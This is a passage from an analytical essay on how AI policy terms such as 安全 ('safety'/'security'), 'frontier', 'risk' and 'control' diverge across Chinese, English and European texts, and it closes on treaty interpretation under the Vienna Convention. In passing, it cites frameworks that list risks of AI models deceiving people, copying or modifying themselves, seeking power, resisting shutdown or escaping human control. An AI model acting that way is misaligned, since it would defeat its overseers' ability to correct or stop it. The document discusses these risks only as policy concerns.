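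Most of these choices follow ordinary English usage, which favors "national security", "data security" and "supply chain security", but "public safety" and "personal safety". TC260 calls the field as a whole "AI safety", which was already the usual name abroad. A translator who chose the idiomatic English for each phrase would produce roughly this text.

Usage does not explain every translation choice. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a single 安全 is translated as "safety and security" in the heading of section 2.1, and also in the introduction to section 5 in the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Chinese does not indicate that the committee had two groups of risks in mind, though English readers will naturally assume it did. It is also unclear why 安全防护 is translated as "security" when it refers to protecting a running model from tampering and "safety"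 when it covers a system's whole life cycle.

TC260's wording does not follow the engineering definitions either. TC260 lists the theft of a model's parameters, the planting of backdoors and attacks with specially crafted inputs among "AI's inherent safety risks", although an engineer would class all three as security risks. Conversely, in section 3.2.2 it warns that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and bad decisions by models used in fields such as driving and medicine can pose "security threats to users' personal safety", even though these errors can occur without an attack.

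Under "supply chain security", TC260 complains that certain countries use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI industry. This concern about chips and foreign policy fits neither "safety" nor "security" in the engineering sense. It is an 安全 risk because the national economy depends on those chips.

Chinese journalists writing in English also use both "safety" and "security". In *Governance framework promotes AI security*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, Qiu (2024) described the new framework as one on "artificial intelligence security". Qiu also wrote of a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem, where TC260's own English has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". Fourteen months later, Jiang (2025) used the official title "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0" in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, but the same page links to a story about China's "security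 governance framework".

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, again in Chinese and English and, as in the year before, during the national cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that China's computer emergency response centre organised the work under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates both cybersecurity and online content.

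SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes in the new version. TC260 added a third category of risk for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy use, introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, and reorganised its guidelines around the stages of a system's life. SESEC lists no rule for translating 安全 among these changes. The framework's title still includes "Safety", but one of the national standards for implementing AI grading has an English title beginning "Cybersecurity Technology".

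Whether China uses "safety" or "security" in English may depend on whether the text is for foreign or domestic readers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, headed its 2024 analysis with the idea that China wanted to lead global standards and that "AI safety" was the term to use for that purpose. Domestic technical documents often have "security" in their English titles. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (2025) issued a standard on assessing the 安全 of AI algorithms, translated as "security" in the English title. In a journal article on large language models, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate 安全治理, a phrase also used in the framework's title, as "Security Governance".

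But China Daily writes for foreigners, and it chose "security" in 2024. A simpler explanation is that people trained in cybersecurity use the word they know. Jia and colleagues grade risks with an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring method that Microsoft developed for threats to software, so "security" suits their article.

### The standard for generative AI services

TC260 itself used both words for documents published in 2024. In February, about six months before the framework, it published 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 (shengchengshi rengong zhineng fuwu anquan jiben yaoqiu), a standard for companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. The committee's English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates many Chinese AI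 documents, translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services".

CSET's choice is easy to defend because the standard mostly concerns what a model might say to its users, which English-speaking AI companies call safety. The committee's choice is also defensible, since it is a cybersecurity committee and the standard includes rules on protecting data. Either title will mislead some readers, as the standard's appendix shows. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

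| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the country's image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition |
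| Infringing other people's rights | 7 | Harming physical or mental health, misusing a person's image, breaching privacy |
| Failing to meet the needs of a particular service | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unreliable answers, for example in medical information |

An engineer who reads "safety" in the title will look for the fifth and smallest group, and perhaps for harm to health in the fourth. If the title says "security", the engineer will look for leaks, and the standard lists a few. Neither word would lead an engineer to expect a rule against harming the country's image. That ban comes from China's 2023 measures on generative AI, and the standard turns it into a requirement that a company can test.

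A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each form of discrimination. The remaining groups have no minimum number of keywords.

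A separate test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would therefore fail. The regulators want it to discuss the political system in an acceptable way, which is very different from what engineers mean by safety or security.

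The standard also covers risks other than speech. Under its general provisions, companies should pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. These are central concerns of AI safety researchers in other countries. The standard sets no question bank or pass mark for them.

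In April 2025 the Chinese authorities issued a version of the document as a national standard, which took effect on 1 November that year. The English title still uses "security" and now begins with "Cybersecurity technology".

### The names of institutes

Organisations' names cause a similar difficulty. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, added that the institute's work would not change. Even so, English readers noticed the new word, which came three days after the American vice-president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

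The institute's normal Chinese name was 人工智能安全研究所 (rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo), which is also the normal translation of its new name. A report that used the standard word both times would therefore give identical old and new names. A journalist can show the change by putting the English names in brackets, which works for readers who know English, or by using 安保 for the new name.

Official translators already merge such names without comment. The credits in the Chinese version of the NCSC guidelines list Georgetown's Center for *Security* and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Center for AI *Safety* a few lines apart, with 安全 in both. The British institute's abbreviation, AISI, is also ambiguous, because "safety" and "security" begin with the same letter. When Geopolitechs mentioned "the UK's AISI" in its article on version 2.0, seven months after the name change, the abbreviation could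 have stood for either name.

In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name is easier to translate because any Chinese version will drop 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

The Chinese translation of the British institute's name obscures the fact that Britain was narrowing the institute's public purpose and expressly leaving speech out. A Chinese official who reads 人工智能安全研究所 and thinks of China's own standard could reasonably assume that an institute for AI 安全 deals with what chatbots say about politics.

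Chinese bodies choose their English names more freely. In February 2025, China presented a network of research institutions as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo), literally "China AI development and 安全 research network", and its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The English name puts "safety" first, where foreign counterparts would look for it, while the Chinese name follows the usual political order, with development first.

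The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which also uses the name Beijing-AISI, is called 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院 (Beijing qianzhan rengong zhineng anquan yu zhili yanjiuyuan) in Chinese. The English name omits 前瞻, "forward-looking", and again uses "safety" for 安全. These English names are better evidence of which foreign organisations the founders wanted to resemble than of what the staff work on.

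### What China means by AI safety

Foreign governments care about these translations partly because they want to know whether China worries about the same dangers. Sheehan and Singer, of the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment (2025), see growing concern about severe risks. They treat version 2.0 of the framework as a detailed account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, and point to its attention to the misuse of open-source models and loss of human control. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows safety research and policy in China, describes a similar trend. It wants more cooperation between China and other countries, so it has some reason to emphasise common ground, but the documents it cites are real.

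The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, warned in July 2025 against accepting "safety" without question as the translation of 安全 in Chinese AI policy. In its view, the term chiefly means political control there, and foreigners who read it as "safety" do so because they hope that is what it means.

Readers cannot settle this from the word 安全 or from the English, since TC260 uses "safety" for a category that includes ideological security. The lists of risks are more useful, although each side can find support in them. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it might one day copy itself, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". The same document also lists "cognitive warfare" and changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

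To address weapons risks, version 1.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive data out of the training material and trace how customers use their systems. These measures are practical and have nothing to do with censorship. Loss of control gets a single sentence, as the last of the "ethical risks", and the corresponding measures concern discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors. This brief treatment suggests that the committee did not take the danger very seriously in 2024.

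Version 2.0 goes further. According to Geopolitechs' summary, its measures include kill switches, training against attacks, and ways to return to an earlier version of a model during development. This supports Sheehan and Singer, at least on the direction of expert opinion. These measures also make it hard to argue that "safety" in the English title is only a polite name for censorship.

Still, companies don't have to act on the framework. To launch a public chatbot in China, they have to satisfy the regulator, whose assessment draws on the generative AI standard. That standard has a pass mark for political content but only a request that companies pay attention to self-copying models and biological weapons. The China Media Project therefore has the stronger argument about what companies had to demonstrate in 2024 and 2025.

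The word "political" could mislead here, because the first group in the standard also includes terrorism, violence and obscenity, which companies in many countries filter, and the nine entries on discrimination would be familiar in Europe. A rule that a model must not promote ethnic hatred can protect minorities or silence complaints about their treatment. To tell which it does, one would need the question banks and the answers that assessors accept, which companies do not normally publish.

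The lack of a test may also reflect the state of the science more than the government's priorities. It is much harder to measure whether a model would escape human control than to write 50 questions about subversion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, acknowledges in a report on AI 安全 that it is harder to test than traditional cybersecurity or data security, and that defences are still at an exploratory stage. The comparison also groups AI 安全 with two fields that English calls "security".

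The clearest evidence of a change would be a compulsory test, with a pass mark, of whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon or resists being shut down. If failing the test could keep a product off the Chinese market, foreign officials would have good reason to treat 人工智能安全 as including what they call AI safety, whichever English word appeared in a document's title.

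## How "frontier", "risk" and "control" change in translation

A compulsory test for dangerous AI would have to specify which models it covers, which dangers count, and when people have lost control of a model. English-speaking drafters often use "frontier", "risk" and "control" to settle these points. The standard equivalents in Chinese and the main European languages are often broader, and English speakers don't use the original words very consistently either. All three words still look easier to translate than 安全 because they have standard equivalents.

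### Frontier

"Frontier AI" is a recent term. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that helped establish it, applied it to highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could seriously threaten public safety. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU accepted, defines it differently. Its definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and some narrow AI, built for a specific purpose, that could cause harm.

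The paper's definition depends on danger, so a dangerous model remains a frontier model even after competitors have built better ones. The Bletchley definition depends mainly on how a model compares with "today's" most advanced models, and it is unclear which date "today" refers to. Nobody has had to decide, because the declaration is not binding. If "today" means November 2023, the definition now covers many models that anyone can download, but it covers only a few if "today" means the day someone applies the definition.

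The usual Chinese translation of "frontier" is 前沿 (qianyan), literally "front edge". Chinese speakers used it for the leading edge of any science long before the term "frontier AI" appeared, and 前沿技术 (qianyan jishu) is the normal phrase for "cutting-edge technology". The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) published a Chinese report on AI misuse in March 2026. Its introduction refers to 以大模型为代表的前沿人工智能技术, "frontier AI technology, represented by large models". In this wording, large models are the typical example of frontier AI, but they need not be the most capable models, and other technologies can also qualify.

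Sometimes 前沿 ("frontier") describes the field in which AI is used rather than the model. Seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the organisers updated the text in July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, translate a new commitment as assessing the risks of the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which they see as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But if "frontier" describes the field, the commitment could apply to a mediocre model used in synthetic biology and not to the country's strongest model if it is used only to answer customer complaints.

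Chinese specialists also use "frontier" in the narrower sense. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which developers may have to restrict a model's development or release. These thresholds make it clear that the framework is not about advanced research in general.

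French has a similar problem and less agreement on the translation. A Canadian press release on Newswire.ca about the Bletchley summit uses *IA de pointe*. *De pointe* describes anything at the leading edge, including high-tech industries unrelated to AI. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a report from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, uses *l'IA à l'état de l'art*, "state-of-the-art AI". A small program for reading X-rays can be state of the art, so the institute adds the English term in brackets and explains that it means the few large general-purpose models above a performance threshold.

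In Spanish, the trade website ESMARTCITY (2023) calls frontier models *modelos fronterizos*. This is closer to the English in form, but *fronterizo* usually describes something on a national border, such as a town or a police post. Without context, a reader might think the phrase refers to border-control software.

The British government used "advanced AI" for the scientific report that followed the summit. The UK Government's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) translates this straightforwardly as *IA avancée*, and the Chinese edition of the 2024 interim report as 先进人工智能 (xianjin rengong zhineng). The Chinese edition translates "general-purpose AI" as 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which is more problematic because it is also the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

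The translators define 通用人工智能 as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, so a careful reader of that report will not be misled. But in other texts 通用 may make a duty narrower than the English, whereas 前沿 may make it broader. The Bletchley definition of the frontier also relies on the phrase "general-purpose". If drafters copied that definition into a treaty and the Chinese version used 通用人工智能 without defining it, the English would cover ordinary chatbots, but a Chinese official could argue that the duty applied only to AGI.

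If a text does not define "frontier" AI, a duty on it could arguably extend to any advanced research. A Chinese lawyer could reasonably argue that 前沿人工智能 includes a university group with an unusual new method and a very small model. An English lawyer could try the same argument, since the European Research Council funds "frontier research" in every subject, including history. The argument would be weaker if the text said "frontier models", because a research method is not a model, and much stronger if it referred to frontier "technology" or "fields".

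A numerical threshold mostly removes the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, that requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The same companies would have to comply whether a translator rendered "frontier" as *de pointe*, *avancé* or *fronterizo*.

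There is also a political objection to the word "frontier". A commentary on Tsinghua CISS's website associates "frontier models" and "existential risks" with the United States, and argues that this language presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. This may be a fair complaint about who gains influence from the term, but it isn't evidence that Chinese readers misunderstand it, since China accepted the Bletchley text and Chinese laboratories have used "frontier" in the titles of their own documents.

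### Risk

Engineers and lawyers have a technical definition of risk. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. A minor error that happens every day and a very unlikely disaster can therefore pose comparable risks. Assessing a risk in this sense requires at least a rough estimate of both probability and severity.

Ordinary English uses "risk" more loosely, either for a harm, as in "bias is a risk of AI", or for a source of harm, as in "a badly protected model is a risk". The Bletchley Declaration notes the potential for "unforeseen risks" from AI that can manipulate content. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unforeseen harm, so "risk" here means little more than "something bad that might happen".

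Chinese has three common words in this area, and an English translator may be tempted to use "risk" for all of them.

| Chinese | Usual English | Typical use | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 风险 (fengxian) | risk | A possible loss that someone can assess and manage | The chance that criminals will misuse a model |
| 危险 (weixian) | danger, dangerous | A serious threat, or something that is harmful by nature | A model that gives working instructions for a weapon |
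| 隐患 (yinhuan) | hidden hazard, hidden danger | A defect or condition that already exists and could lead to an accident | A backdoor that nobody has noticed |

The difference between 风险 and 隐患 already matters in Chinese law. The Work Safety Law requires companies to grade their 风险 and apply controls to match, but to find and eliminate 隐患. A factory can clear a blocked fire exit, but it cannot reduce the chance of fire to zero. If a translator used "risk" for 隐患 in an AI agreement, the English version would require companies to eliminate risks, which no company can do. The opposite mistake would let a company that found a backdoor record it as an acceptable risk and leave it in place.

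The verb can also change the duty. Chinese texts often combine 风险 (fengxian, "risk") with 防范 (fangfan, "guard against" or "prevent"). A duty to prevent risk sounds more demanding than a duty to manage it, which suggests a continuing process that may leave some risk behind. After an accident, a government might have more trouble showing that it had complied with a duty to prevent risk. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to work together on 风险防范 (fengxian fangfan, "risk prevention"), but the initiative is not binding, and the phrase probably means only that they should take precautions.

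The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) describes the risks of AI as 难以预知 (nanyi yuzhi), "difficult to foresee", in Chinese, but as "unpredictable" in English. A company that tries hard enough can foresee a risk that is difficult to foresee, but not one that is truly unpredictable. If a binding text on liability contained this difference, a developer could use the English to argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, while the injured party could use the Chinese to argue that the developer should have tested more.

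安全 creates a further ambiguity when it comes before "risk". At Bletchley, governments agreed to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern". The state-owned Chinese newspaper Global Times (2023) translated this as 共同关注的人工智能安全风险. The translation is accurate, but a Chinese reader may take it to include risks to state security.

Governments that agree on the word "risk" may still measure it differently. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260's framework grades AI risks by application scenario, scale and level of intelligence. These factors are useful because a mistake by a capable, widely used model in a hospital can do more harm than a mistake by a toy. But none of them is a probability, so a "high risk" under this system might be a severe but very unlikely event. An official who compared Chinese grades with a list based on probability and severity would be comparing different quantities.

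American and Chinese experts have tried to define some of these terms in parallel glossaries for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. For the American side, Brookings (2024), a think tank in Washington, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would do one of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population;
- make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, though not necessarily forever.

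The threshold for an existential risk uses the same percentages, applied to the whole world. It is lower than the threshold many philosophers use, human extinction or something close to it.

These thresholds are very high. Twenty percent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a catastrophic risk can involve the death or serious injury of just over 50 people in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. Zhang and colleagues use a similar threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The two American definitions of "catastrophic risk" therefore differ by a factor of more than a million in the number of people, and translation did not cause the difference.

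The American definitions also specify how bad the event must be, but not how likely. In this respect they are closer to the everyday use of "risk" than to the technical one.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) came out of a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where the Chinese and American teams discussed 20 terms and each defined nine. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual text in Chinese and English, covers a single term, 失控 (shikong), "loss of control". The military lawyer Li Qiang, who wrote it, describes how AI might escape human direction and what developers should do about it, but gives no number of victims or amount of damage. Li's definition depends on how control is lost, so a minor malfunction could satisfy it without coming near the American experts' threshold for a catastrophe,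 which they define by its size.

### Control and oversight in European languages

People can control a system by directing it, supervising it while it runs, or checking afterwards what it did. A driver directs a car, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal supervises, and an inspector checks the car after a crash. English speakers mostly use "control" for directing, "oversight" for supervising, and "audit" or "inspection" for checking afterwards, although "oversight" can include audits.

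The English word "control" is vague enough to cause problems even before it is translated. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI do not first establish what control is. They propose basing it on the "setting and getting of goals". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that the phrase "loss of control" appears in SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several companies' safety policies, but that there is no shared understanding of it that policymakers could act on.

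French *contrôle* can cover all three activities, but in everyday use it tends to mean checking. A *contrôleur* inspects train tickets, and a *contrôle fiscal* is a tax audit. However, *perte de contrôle* has the same meaning as English "loss of control". An international court had to address the difference between "public control" and its French counterpart as early as 1924, in the Mavrommatis case.

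Article 8 of the Council of Europe convention on AI is headed "Transparency and oversight" in English and *Transparence et contrôle* in French. It requires each party to have adequate transparency and oversight rules, suited to the context and the risks. If a government publishes how its system for awarding benefits works and audits the decisions once a year, a French lawyer could easily call the audit a *contrôle*. An English lawyer might ask whether anyone was monitoring the system between audits, but could not be certain that "oversight" required it.

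The difference in Article 8 is small, because both words are broad and each party has to choose its own measures. A bigger problem could arise if someone translated the French into a third language and took *contrôle* to mean the power to direct the system. That translation would impose a much stronger duty than the English.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

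| Language | Heading of Article 14 | Literal meaning | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Human oversight | – | have the system "effectively overseen" |
| French | *Contrôle humain* | human checking or control | exercise *un contrôle effectif* |
| German | *Menschliche Aufsicht* | human supervision | have it *wirksam beaufsichtigt*, "effectively supervised" |
| Spanish | *Supervisión humana* | human supervision | have it *vigilados de manera efectiva*, "effectively watched" |

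The rest of the article largely settles how much control a person must have. In every language version, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Taken alone, the Spanish verb might suggest that a person only needs to watch, and the French noun that the person needs to be in charge. But a company could not rely on the Spanish verb to justify letting its staff monitor the system without being able to stop it.

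French translators can also use *supervision* for "oversight". The UK Government's French report on AI safety describes AI agents as working with little or no *supervision humaine*, and keeps *perte de contrôle* for loss of control. The French AI Act instead uses *contrôle humain* for human oversight. Someone using both texts could therefore correctly write that a model was under *contrôle humain* during a *perte de contrôle*, meaning that somebody was watching it but could no longer direct it.

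Russian контроль (kontrol) also tends to mean checking or monitoring. A контролёр (kontrolyor), like a French *contrôleur*, inspects tickets, and the word for steering a machine or running an organisation is управление (upravleniye). But контроль can also mean power over something, and the preposition after it helps show which meaning is intended. Контроль за (kontrol za) is usually monitoring, while контроль над (kontrol nad) is closer to control over something, as in the Russian term for arms control. If a translator leaves out the preposition, as in "human control", readers can't use it to tell the two meanings apart.

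### Four Chinese words for control

Chinese texts on AI use several words that contain 控 (kong), "control". The basic one is 控制 (kongzhi). In Tsinghua CISS's glossary entry on loss of control, Li explains it as mastering or directing something so that it stays within bounds. This meaning is close to that of the English word, and closer to directing something than to checking it afterwards. Supervision is usually called 监督 (jiandu) instead.

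管控 (guankong) is harder to translate because it combines managing with controlling. Li quotes a passage on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from TC260's framework that uses the word twice in one sentence. The English version of the entry calls developers' handling of dangerous knowledge "management" and the existing international arrangements against such weapons "control systems", so English readers cannot see that the Chinese uses the same word for both.

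The term 管控 (guankong), which can mean "control" or "manage", raises a similar problem. A 2025 article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which warns against treating AI like nuclear technology, uses it both for the global regime on nuclear technology and, in its title, for dealing with the international risks of AI. A nuclear-style control system could include inspections and export limits, while "managing" AI risks could mean holding an annual meeting. If a US–China text used 管控 for AI risks, the American side would need to ask which meaning was intended. The context may help, since Chinese diplomats also speak of 管控分歧 (guankong fenqi), which is usually translated as "managing differences".

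失控, "loss of control", is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. The two expert glossaries differ on when it applies to AI:

- For the Americans, loss of control is a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system".
- Li's definition has two alternatives. Either the system fails to operate according to the goals that people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

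The first alternative in Li's definition is broad. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps taking boxes to the wrong shelf while an employee watches with a finger on the off switch. On a literal reading of Li's text, the robot is out of control because it is not pursuing the intended goal, but under the American definition it is not, because the employee can still stop it. A duty to report every loss of control could produce thousands of reports under the Chinese definition and hardly any under the American one.

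Li's entry also includes a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a model how to build them. English-speaking researchers would normally call this misuse, since the model does what the user asks. The phrase is natural in Chinese because it refers here to losing control of the knowledge. Without this context, readers of the English translation could wrongly conclude that Chinese experts are describing a model that resists human control.

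Elsewhere in the entry, the English version translates 失控风险 (shikong fengxian), the risk of losing control, as "loss-of-control AI risks" in one place and "uncontrolled risks" in another. The second translation blurs the term because "uncontrolled risks" would normally mean risks that nobody has brought under control, such as pollution from a factory without filters, even if nobody has lost control of the factory.

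New America's *Translation* (2019) renders 安全可控 (anquan kekong), in a draft pledge by China's AI industry, as "secure/safe and controllable". The slash leaves the reader to choose between safety and security. Neither 可控 (kekong) nor "controllable" specifies which person or body is in control.

Sometimes the state is the one meant to have control. China's National Security Law calls for core technologies, critical infrastructure and important data systems to be 安全可控. The aim is to keep the country from depending on technology that foreigners could disable or spy on. A related slogan, 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), "independent and controllable", is largely about replacing foreign suppliers.

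In discussions of advanced AI, "controllable" usually means controllable by humans. TC260's framework, as Li quotes it, says that AI should develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way and always remain under human control. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) more explicitly treats "controllability" as another name for "human control" and says people should be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what an AI system does. Most of these are tasks for an operator. The glossary is the work of experts, though, and does not bind the government.

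Under TC260's framework, developers should block undesired outputs to ensure the 可控性 (kekongxing), "controllability", of generated content. The company operates the filter, but in China the state decides much of what it must catch. Whether 可控 means control by the operator or by the state therefore depends on the topic. It usually means control by people in passages about autonomous machines, usually control by the country in passages about supply chains, and both in passages about content. Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, which Zhang and colleagues quote, could support any of these readings.

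The American glossary separates two abilities that the Chinese one combines. In the American glossary, "controllability" means understanding, regulating and managing a system's decisions and output, while "governability" covers the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. A negotiator who accepted a Chinese proposal on "controllability" might not realise that the Chinese experts include the power to terminate the system in that term. The negotiator might welcome this, since most American safety researchers also want such a power.

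"Effective control" is a more dangerous phrase because it already has a meaning in international law. Li explains that a state has effective control of an armed group's conduct only if it gave direct orders for the acts in question. It has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military operations. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI by analogy. But the tests are for deciding when a state is responsible for other people's actions, not whether anyone can stop a machine. A company could lack effective control of an AI agent in this legal sense, because it never ordered the harmful act, and still be able to shut the agent down immediately.

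### Human control in the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have argued longest over "human control" in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. The talks began in Geneva in 2014. In 2023, states asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, so the group could work on wording before states decided whether the instrument would be binding.

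The expert group's 2025 working draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Many governments and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", while American policy requires weapons that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Brookings notes. A commander can exercise judgement when deciding to launch a weapon but have no power over it afterwards, whereas control suggests that some influence continues. Using both words therefore gives each side something it wanted, and "context-appropriate" leaves room to argue about how much judgement and control is enough.

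Any final text is likely to appear in the six UN languages. The table gives common equivalents of "human control" in the other five.

| Language | Common equivalent | Main senses of the word for "control" |
|---|---|---|
| French | *contrôle humain* | checking, inspection; also power to direct |
| Spanish | *control humano* | checking, inspection; also command |
| Russian | контроль со стороны человека (kontrol so storony cheloveka) | checking, monitoring; also power over something |
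| Chinese | 人类控制 (renlei kongzhi) | directing, keeping within bounds |
| Arabic | سيطرة بشرية (saytara bashariyya) | dominance, command |

The Chinese and Arabic expressions sound closest to directing the weapon. Arabic translators could also choose رقابة (raqaba), which means supervision and is closer to the French and Russian terms. If a drone attacked a convoy and an officer reviewed the recording the next day, a government might call the review a form of контроль or *contrôle*. That would be a poor argument in a text about the use of force, because the review comes too late to protect the people in the convoy, but the noun alone would not rule it out.

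English versions of China's 2022 working paper for the talks differ in wording. Tsinghua CISS's 2024 glossary says in one passage that acceptable autonomous weapons must be used "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably". In another, it quotes the English working paper, which says weapons should be "secure, reliable, manageable". "Controllably" and "manageable" probably both translate 可控. The difference matters because a headquarters may be able to manage a weapon through procedures and training even if a soldier cannot control it once it is in flight.

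The working paper's definition of an "unacceptable" weapon matters more than either adjective. It lists five features: the weapon is lethal, operates with no human intervention or control during the whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and extend its own functions beyond what people expect. If a ban covers only weapons with all five features, a weapon with an off switch falls outside it.

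The American experts' definition of "meaningful human control", which comes from two scholars and not from official policy, sets a stricter standard for the operator, who must make a conscious and informed decision and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. The Chinese experts say that the phrase is not an official military term, but they take it to require human confirmation at critical points, including before a strike. A soldier who can switch off a drone but does not know what it is about to hit would meet neither group's standard, yet the drone would still fall outside the working paper's category of unacceptable weapons. Governments could therefore accept 人类控制 as a perfect translation of "human control" and still disagree about whether to ban such a drone.

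## How Article 33 of the Vienna Convention resolves a divergence

If the authentic texts of a treaty diverge and the parties disagree about what it requires, an interpreter, such as a judge, arbitrator or government lawyer, applies Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article treats all the authentic texts as expressing a single agreement, so the interpreter has to look for a meaning they can share before preferring one of them.

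According to Arginelli (2013), in *The interpretation of multilingual tax treaties*, a League of Nations expert called in 1926 for work on the problem of diverging treaty texts, and a group at Harvard published a draft rule in 1935. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, drafted Article 33. Its special rapporteur, Sir Humphrey Waldock, submitted a first version in July 1964, and states adopted the final text in 1969. Waldock's version gave specific answers for some kinds of divergence, which the Commission dropped, but tribunals have sometimes reached the same answers.

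### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 gives authentic texts equal authority unless one is designated to prevail. Under paragraph 2, a version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. A tribunal may still use an official translation as evidence of what the parties meant.

Under paragraph 3, the treaty's terms are "presumed to have the same meaning in each authentic text". The commentary to Waldock's draft explains that a treaty in several languages is legally one treaty, with one set of terms and one common intention. An official who reads only Spanish can rely on the Spanish text until somebody shows that another text differs.

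Under paragraph 4, the interpreter first applies Articles 31 and 32, the ordinary rules for interpreting any treaty, to see whether they remove the difference. If they don't, the interpreter adopts the meaning that "best reconciles the texts" in view of the treaty's object and purpose, which is what the treaty as a whole is meant to achieve.

Article 31 requires the interpreter to read a treaty's terms in good faith and give them their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the treaty, with its preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also consider what the parties later agreed about the treaty's meaning, how they have applied it, and other relevant rules of international law.

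Article 32 allows supplementary evidence, mainly the preparatory work (the drafts and negotiating records) and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. An interpreter can use this evidence to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but can use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

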